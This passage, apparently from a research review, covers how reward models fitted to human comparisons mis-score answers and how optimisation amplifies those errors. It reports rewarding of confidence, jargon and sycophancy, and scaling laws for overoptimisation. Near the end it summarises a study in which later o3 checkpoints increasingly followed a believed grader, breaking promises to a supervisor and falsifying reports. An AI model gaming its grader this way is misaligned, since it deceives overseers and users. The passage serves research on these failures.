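The evidence about confident tone is more direct. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of paid raters scored the answers' overall quality, and another marked their errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

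The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The raters were misjudging something that can be checked. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels are an imperfect standard, but only a large bias would reverse the comparison.

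Confidence and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't show that confidence raised the quality scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. But factual errors had much less weight in the scores than refusals to answer, so an error could lower an answer's score only slightly.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how tone affects five public reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of otherwise unchanged answers. When they hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, which a difference in content can't explain. Fein and colleagues did not examine the models' training labels, so it is unclear from this experiment where the tendency came from.

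### Length and formatting

Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and score is weak evidence of a bias towards length itself. Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems because padding a solution doesn't affect whether its answer is correct. For each problem, a language model wrote an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words).

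The oldest of the five reward models did no better than chance when the correct and incorrect solutions had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct solution once that was padded, because it was responding to the padding. Several newer models had the opposite fault, although their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards length. Padding a correct solution made these models more likely to score an incorrect one above it.

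Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with both their training labels and new human judgments. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all fitted to the same collection of comparisons.

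In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that collection, when only one answer contained a list, raters chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models scored the answer with the list higher 89.5 per cent of the time. The fresh raters chose lists about as often and disagreed with the models on only about 15 per cent of pairs, so the models seem to have learned people's preference for lists rather than exaggerated it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs.

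Jargon gave a very different result. In the training comparisons, raters chose the answer with jargon only 54.4 per cent of the time when the other had none. Yet the reward models favoured jargon so strongly that they disagreed with the majority of new raters on more than half of the rewritten pairs. They did the same with vague answers. On average, people slightly disliked the five features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models favoured them (+0.36).

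Much of this counts as extrapolation error under the fresh-rater test, because people rejected the answers that the reward models scored highly. The models had turned a weak tendency in the labels, or an association with something else that raters liked, into a strong tendency in the score. A reward model that predicted people better would make fewer errors of this kind. The difference in sign is hard to dismiss, but the exact sizes are uncertain because there were only 100 pairs per feature, all in English and without follow-up questions.

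Fitting a model to more human comparisons can also reduce its reliance on style. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two public reward models, one of which had additional training on 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. A language model labelled features of each answer, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to each model's score. The additional training raised the contribution of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81.

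Even after this training, the reward model contradicted the human label on 26 per cent of pairs. Some of these labels may have been wrong. The language model that labelled the features agreed with the human choice on only 34 per cent of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86 per cent of the pairs that the reward model got right both times. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone often made the mismatches worse.

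Regressions like this one may miss effects that appear only when features occur together. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) used the same public dataset and found that features such as length had weak effects on their own but influenced preferences in combination.

### Agreement with the user

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human comparisons and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Later measurements are more mixed, partly because agreement can mean either flattering someone's opinion or endorsing a false statement.

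Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery with questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Their raters chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar or slightly lower rate. Despite the similar rates, the models disagreed with the raters' majority choice on about 41 per cent of the individual pairs. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, so replacing people with an AI judge could make this bias worse.

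*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports that a reward model fitted to an AI labeller's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the labeller followed written principles that explicitly discouraged it.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement with false statements. They selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. With the suggestion added, the five models they tested favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.

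The 63 per cent figure came from the oldest model and is hard to interpret, because that model may simply be unstable when the prompt changes. When the user suggested the correct answer, the model favoured it only 60 per cent of the time, although it had ranked it first without any suggestion. Another model followed wrong suggestions 58 per cent of the time and correct ones 99.6 per cent, which is much clearer evidence of deference to the user.

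These tests begin with a finished reward model, so they can't show that labels caused the bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It added sycophantic phrases to preference data so that they became a strong but unreliable sign of the better answer. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model was vulnerable to these phrases and became less accurate on natural examples, particularly when many comparisons contained them.

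### How optimisation amplifies agreement

A tilt in the scores matters because training acts on it. Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the effect. Let *g* be 1 when an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 when it corrects it. If π\* is the exact solution to the RLHF objective and β is the weight of the KL penalty, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

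The left-hand side is the change in the rate of agreement. The covariance measures how much agreement and the exponentiated reward vary together across the base policy's answers, and *Z* normalises the new probabilities so that they add up to one. Under the exponential reweighting, the new rate of agreement is the base policy's average of *g* × e^(*r*/β), divided by *Z*. Subtracting the old rate leaves the covariance divided by *Z*.

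For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where *p* is the base policy's rate of agreement, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average values of e^(*r*/β) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the earlier example of a 60 per cent majority for a false belief, the agreeing answer scored about 0.41 higher and the base policy gave each answer half the time. With β at 0.5, *m*₁ is 2.25 if *m*₀ is 1, so *Z* is 1.625 and the change is 0.19, the same rise from 50 to 69 per cent as before.

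The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero if the base policy almost never endorses the false belief, so a policy that is confident of the facts has little sycophancy to amplify. But a large enough difference in scores can outweigh this small factor, as it did for the rare answer C in the three-answer example.

When optimisation is weak, e^(*r*/β) is approximately 1 + *r*/β. The change is then approximately *p*(1 − *p*)/β multiplied by the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. Agreement rises if the gap is positive and falls if it is negative.

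Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can outweigh the average difference between two kinds of answer. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95 per cent of correcting answers score 0 and the other 5 per cent score 3. Agreeing answers then score 0.85 higher on average. If the base policy agrees half the time, optimisation raises agreement to 58 per cent when β is 1 but lowers it to 26 per cent when β is 0.5, because the stronger optimisation lets the rare high-scoring corrections dominate. The effect could also be harmful, if a few high-scoring agreeing answers outweighed an average that favours the truth.

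Best-of-n has a similar formula. The change in agreement is *n* times the covariance between *g* and *U*^(*n*−1), where *U* is the share of base-policy answers that score no higher than the given answer. As *n* grows, the change depends increasingly on which kind of answer is more common among the highest-scoring answers.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

To connect the gap to the labels, Shapira and colleagues consider mixed pairs, each with one agreeing answer *y*₁ and one correcting answer *y*₀. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly and data is unlimited, then

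$$\text{mean reward gap}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}{1-P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}\right]$$

where the average covers mixed pairs drawn from the base policy. The quantity inside the brackets is the log-odds that a rater chooses agreement. It can become very large or very negative, so lopsided comparisons count for much more in this average than they do in a tally of choices.

A majority for agreement is therefore not enough to make the gap positive. Suppose 90 per cent of agreeing answers beat any correction 60 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent are so crude that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09. Agreeing answers therefore have the lower average score, and weak optimisation reduces sycophancy. Conversely, a reward model could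 favour agreement on average even if raters chose the correction most of the time.

Real choices won't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the average log-odds is +0.32 but the best-fitting scores have a gap of −0.07. They also prove that the gap must be positive if

$$\text{average log-odds} \;>\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where ε is the fitted model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent, an average log-odds above 0.22 is enough.

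Their experiment covered three public reward models, all fitted to human comparisons. The sign of the gap correctly predicted whether best-of-n would raise or lower sycophancy. Roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts favoured agreement, and this share was similar for models with about 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The answers in the best-of-n step came from a different language model, so the prediction was not specific to one generator. A policy trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

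Shapira and colleagues did not measure how often raters chose agreement on these prompts, so they could not test the log-odds result. They also produced the two kinds of answer by instructing a language model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. They acknowledge that the supportive answers may have scored well partly because of their encouraging style.

Raters might favour agreement for two reasons. An agreeing answer may seem kinder, or the rater may hold the same false belief as the user. If shared false beliefs explain much of the bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. This is a conjecture, but developers could test it by having different people judge the same answers.

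### One score for raters who want different things

A reward model can also misrepresent people when none of them has made a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students about university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose they make up 80 per cent of raters and each loses 1 unit of value when an answer mentions the grant, while each of the others gains 20. Mentioning the grant then adds an average of 3.2 units per rater. But 80 per cent of raters choose the answer that leaves it out, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher.

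Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons among more than two answers ranks them by Borda count, a measure from voting theory, when every pair is equally likely to appear in the data. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. The result holds whatever hidden differences lie behind the raters' choices.

The ranking can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank a short answer first, a detailed one second and a padded one last. The other 40 per cent, who want detail, rank the detailed answer first, the padded one second and the short one last.

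| Answer | Chance of beating the short answer | Chance of beating the detailed answer | Chance of beating the padded answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Detailed | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Padded | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

The detailed answer gets the highest score. The best-fitting scores predict that 58 per cent of raters would choose it over the short answer, but only 40 per cent do. Without the padded answer, which every rater ranks below the detailed one, the short answer would get the highest score.

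Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60 per cent falsely ranked the padded answer above the detailed one, the detailed answer's average would fall to 0.4 and the short answer would win with 0.6.

The detailed answer may still be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Whether it is the best choice depends on how much each group cares, which comparisons don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when such differences are hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

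Their experiment with real labels used a public dataset in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They fitted reward models to each part and to the whole, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model fitted to the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 3.7 per cent for the model fitted to the harmlessness labels and 25.1 per cent for the model fitted to both. Discarding the helpfulness labels would not have solved the problem, because the harmlessness model was no better than guessing at judging helpfulness, with an accuracy of 49.5 per cent.

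Individual mistakes can distort the ranking in the same way if some answers are harder to judge than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated answers with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raters judged answers below 0.8 correctly. For the rest, they put the value at double its true level half the time and at zero the other half, so the average judgment was still correct. An answer worth 0.9 then has the same Borda count, and so the same score, as an easily judged answer worth 0.4. The reassuring result about random noise doesn't apply here because it requires the errors to have the same distribution for every answer, not just to average zero.

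### When a supposed error is a real taste

If people like lists, detail and a confident tone, it may seem presumptuous to call these preferences errors. This objection is strongest for lists, because raters chose them in the training data, new raters chose them again, and people can find a list easier to read without believing anything false.

It also applies partly to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information. It also notes that in a reward model without any correction for length, the relationship flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, as one would expect if extra words gradually add less. Penalties that treat all extra length as a fault can therefore remove something that people value. Fein and colleagues avoid this by counting length as a bias only when it changes the score while correctness stays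 the same, as when padding makes a correct solution lose to an incorrect one.

The same distinction applies to tone. Enjoying a confident answer is a taste, but overlooking a factual error because the answer sounds confident is a mistake. A rater who knows that a user's statement is false may still choose the answer that agrees with it because agreeing seems kinder. That could be a considered preference, but it is the rater's, and the user is left with a false belief. Researchers could separate ignorance from taste by telling raters which answer is false and asking them to choose again.

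## Experiments that optimise against a stand-in for human judgment

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid people to compare summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained a policy against it. Raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters over the posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters predicted the raters' choices almost as accurately as one person could.

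To test how far optimisation could go, the researchers also trained a range of policies against an earlier reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse even as the reward model predicted further improvement. At the extreme, the model's scores were anti-correlated with the raters' preferences, which points to extrapolation error. The near-human accuracy was measured on a later reward model, not the one used in this experiment.

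One weakness of the later reward model was that it undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. Other people preferred the edited version 76 per cent of the time, but the model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time.

Experiments like this are expensive. Every policy needs a fresh batch of human comparisons, and small differences in quality take many comparisons to measure.

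### A large model in place of the raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the raters with a reward model. They used a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had fitted to human comparisons, called it the gold model, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these comparisons, holding back a tenth for testing. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and measured the gold reward of the policy's answers.

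The gold model can easily score any answer, however strange, so researchers can measure overoptimisation by comparing the score that the policy is maximising with the gold score at every stage.

One of the questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With a reward model of 12 million parameters, best-of-n chose these answers:

| Answers drawn | Chosen answer | Reward model's score | Gold score |
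|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The reward model scored the tornado answer far above the sponge answer, while the gold model scored it far below. Results for single questions are erratic, so Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to averages over many questions.

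The table also shows the main limit of the design. The riddle's answer is a sponge, but the gold model prefers the pothole, so the pothole counts as the better answer. The experiment can reveal extrapolation error, where a smaller reward model departs from the judge it was supposed to copy, but not judgment error, because it treats the judge as correct. If a gold model had learned from raters to favour answers that endorse a user's false beliefs, a policy that always endorsed such beliefs would appear to have improved. Gao and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their work, and note that real raters may choose options that only appear to match what they want.

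A gold model may also extrapolate badly. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used one with 32 billion parameters, fitted to Reddit votes on human-written stories. It matched the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. As they point out, this doesn't establish that its ratings are reliable for stories written by a policy. In one of their training runs, the policy's gold rating, calculated from wins in pairwise comparisons, rose to 803 and then fell to 501. Quality may have dropped that sharply, but part of the fall could come from the gold model's errors on unfamiliar stories.

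### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the base policy. If *R* is the rise in the average gold score since the start, in standard deviations, their results follow two curves:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

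The coefficient α reflects how quickly optimisation raises the gold score, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Each method has its own α and β, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the number of draws, *n*, determines *d*.

If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the slope of the best-of-n curve, α − 2β*d*, reaches zero at *d* = α/2β = 2.5. The gain there is α²/4β, or 1.25 standard deviations, and the KL divergence is 2.5² = 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 draws. With 60,000 draws, *d* is 3.16 and the gain falls to 1.16. Halving β to 0.1 would double the peak gain, but reaching it would take about 200 billion draws.

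Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 draws, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). The curve can't be exactly right for very small amounts of optimisation, because its slope at zero is infinite.

Independent, normally distributed errors wouldn't cause this decline, because selecting for a higher score would still raise expected quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model learns to favour length, and it keeps doing so even when extra words no longer help.

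### What a larger reward model or more data changes

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size while β fell steadily, so a larger reward model mostly delayed the decline in gold score. Since the larger and smaller models learned from the same gold labels, this is direct evidence that a more accurate copy of the judge is also a better training goal, as scored by that judge.

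More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Showing a model the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely reduced its loss on held-out comparisons, from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693). Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. In the summarisation experiment, which used real raters, doubling the data raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 per cent, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 per cent.

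Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size had little effect on overoptimisation. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Reinforcement learning moves much further from the base policy than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal reward-model scores, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

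Researchers have since reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. One such study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), reports that the decline was hard to observe with as much best-of-n sampling as its authors could run, so they added 25 per cent label noise to make it clearer. With clean labels and modest sampling, a developer might never reach the peak.

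Periodically fitting a new reward model to the policy's latest answers also reduces overoptimisation. In the gold-reward simulation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimisation shrank over successive rounds, though the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

A different design uses real human comparisons throughout. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. This check reveals errors specific to one model or its half of the data, but not mistakes the raters share, since both models would learn them.

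### A plateau that hides damage

The gold score doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They used the average score of two 8-billion-parameter models as the gold reward, and chose one Qwen and one Llama reward model with the same held-out accuracy, 79.8 per cent. By the end of training, between 41 and 66 per cent of the rise in the reward model's score had no matching rise in the gold score, which mostly levelled off and ended no more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

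The average did not show large changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, up from 83 per cent for the original Qwen policy and 95 per cent for the original Llama policy.

Training against the Llama reward model instead made both policies leave more ordinary factual questions unanswered, and they typically explained how to look the answer up. The share of unanswered questions rose from 10 to 67 per cent for the Qwen policy and from 21 to 98 per cent for the Llama policy. Fabrication fell, but so did the share of correct answers, from 41 to 21 per cent for Qwen and from 35 to 2 per cent for Llama.

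Neither reward model was good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. When a user suggested a wrong answer, both models scored replies that adopted it about as highly as replies that didn't, but the gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for the replies that adopted it. The smaller models had therefore failed to learn something their judge took into account. Prompts with false premises were rare in the training data, so this failure would be easy to miss in an accuracy test.

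Wang and colleagues also checked the gold reward against two language models from an unrelated family, which agreed with it on 85 and 86 per cent of pairs. This makes a defect unique to the gold models less likely, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that language models share with one another or with people.

### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly to fit the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Its starting point is the exponential reweighting that exactly solves the RLHF objective. Rearranging it gives the score in terms of the policy:

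$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Here β is again the weight of the KL penalty. The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another, so a developer can substitute this expression into the usual loss and train the policy on it, with the policy acting as its own reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened and the policies moved further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. Policies with weak penalties often did best after seeing only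 a quarter of the data. The smallest policies deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, trained with one of the other two methods, showed little or no decline. The formula Gao and colleagues devised for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well.

This is puzzling at first, because DPO never uses a reward model to score new answers. Rafailov and colleagues explain it with a prompt that has three possible answers. One comparison favours the first answer over the second, another favours the reverse, and neither includes the third. If the base policy gives the first two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives each of them 50 per cent therefore fits the data exactly as well as one that gives each of them 1 per cent and the third answer 98 per cent. Real datasets omit almost every possible answer, so training can move probability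 towards answers that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods did this in a small simulated environment.

DPO therefore doesn't avoid extrapolation error. This experiment used GPT-4 in place of human raters, so, like the gold-reward studies, it can't detect mistakes by the judge.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data on their curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence from the base policy that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

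$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

They derive it from a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each answer relevant with probability *p*. Under these assumptions, no method of using the comparisons can produce an average gain above

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data limit depends on how many relevant answers the comparisons cover. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one gives an average result. The best of *N* independent draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log *N*) above the mean, so the limit for 2*pM* answers is about σ√(2 log(2*pM*)). The budget limit is derived similarly, since best-of-n needs a divergence of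 roughly log *n* to pick the best of *n* answers.

Suppose σ is 1, *p* is 0.01 and the developer has 10,000 comparisons. The data term is log(201), or 5.3, so the gain can't exceed √(2 × 5.3) = 3.3 standard deviations. With a budget of 2, the limit is 2.0, and doubling the budget raises it to 2.8. Increasing the budget beyond 5.3 doesn't raise the limit further, because the developer can't tell from the data which of the additional answers are good.

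Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing the KL budget in line with log(*pM*). If the budget grows more slowly, the developer gives up possible improvement, and if it grows faster, the policy may overoptimise. Each doubling of the data justifies adding log 2, or about 0.69, to the budget. For best-of-n, adding 0.69 to the divergence means doubling *n*, so the number of draws can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Developers can use this advice to decide how quickly to raise the budget, but not where to start, because they don't know *p*.

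To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model judged 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, drawing up to 8,192 answers for each. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold score at any *n*.

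For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √log *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks and a line in log *M* explained 99.0 per cent, so the results for this model can't separate the two formulas. Lines in √*M* and *M* explained only 80.3 and 57.1 per cent. For the two larger reward models, statistical tests favoured √log *M* when the labels were free of noise. The √log *M* fit remained good, at about 95 to 96 per cent, when random noise changed 33.6 per cent of the labels. It also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting of the sampled answers.

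Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. At 300,000 comparisons, √log *M* is 3.55. Doubling the data raises it by 2.7 per cent, to 3.65. A 500-fold increase in data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises it by 40 per cent. Doubling √log *M* from 3.55 would require about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons. The gain need not change by the same percentages, because the fitted line also contains a constant.

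The theory explains diminishing returns better than it explains falling quality. In the limit, the quality it predicts levels off once the budget exceeds what the data can support. Quality falls only if the reward model wrongly gives some unfamiliar answers high scores instead of treating them as average. Like Marklund and colleagues' main theorem, the theory also assumes that one answer's quality provides no information about another's.

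Aouad and colleagues enlarged the data by adding prompts, so their experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. They also chose the best *n* for each reward model using the gold score, which would be expensive for a developer with only human raters. They acknowledge that they haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

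### When a policy follows what it has learned about its grader

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not. A more capable system might learn that something is grading it and act on what it knows about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this behaviour in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

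They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they said the reverse. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader rather than users. The documents had to include both preferences because a model trained only on what the grader rewards might reasonably infer that users want the same thing.

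Højmark and colleagues repeated this with two other features of programming style, and with OpenAI's leadership or European Union law in place of users. Across 14 coding tests, later versions more strongly followed the grader over each alternative. The versions differed much less when the conflict in the documents was between two of the other parties. The trend towards the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, but smaller and mixed on the other two.

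A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep its word or break it to finish the task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set swapped the two. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
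|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar change.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. Later versions of o3 might also learn the documents' contents better, or have more chance to recall them because they reason for longer. The researchers examined these explanations and concluded that they don't adequately account for the trend.

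The documents described an automatic grader of computer code, so this is only indirect evidence about reward models fitted to human comparisons. If the same tendency arises there, a policy would favour answers it predicts will score well, whether extrapolation or judgment errors make the scores wrong. It might also find such answers sooner. Shang and colleagues' proof that wrong scores do little harm depends on the policy being very unlikely to produce the wrongly scored answers, but a policy that can already predict what its grader rewards may not need to find them by chance.

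## Comparisons of reward-model accuracy with the results of training

The surest way to find out whether a reward model is a good training goal is to train a policy against it, but this takes a lot of computation. Each training run in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 16 GPUs for two days. Scoring a typical reward model on the paper's benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers of known quality, took about eight minutes. Developers therefore rely heavily on benchmark scores, which are useful only if they predict the results of training.

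### What the benchmarks compare

The most widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), has a chosen and a rejected answer for each of its prompts, which cover chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them previously unreleased questions from real users. On most of them, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 50 to 25 per cent. Leading models score about 20 points lower on the successor than on *RewardBench*.

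Malik and colleagues mostly define the right answer by correctness, not popularity. Some prompts include an instruction that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u". For factual questions, they told language models to include subtle errors, then kept only the answers whose accuracy two other language models agreed on. Questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" have several right answers, and a reward model does best if it gives them all similar scores, higher than that of any wrong answer.

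A benchmark of this kind can detect some judgment errors, because a reward model that has learned to score confident falsehoods highly will lose points on the factual questions. But the benchmark's answers come from a fixed pool of about 20 language models, and a policy in training will produce different answers.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of optimising a policy against it. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, with a different share of the labels reversed for each, and optimised a policy against each model. They then treated each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the rise in gold score from optimising the copy by the rise from optimising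 the gold model. A result of 1 means the copy was as good to optimise as the gold model.

The copy's accuracy on *RewardBench* comparisons had a correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. A linear fit on accuracy would therefore account for about 56 per cent of the variation in the ratio for best-of-n and 41 per cent for reinforcement learning. Copies with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

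Accuracy would determine the outcome if a reward model's errors were independent noise, with both noise and true quality normally distributed. In that case

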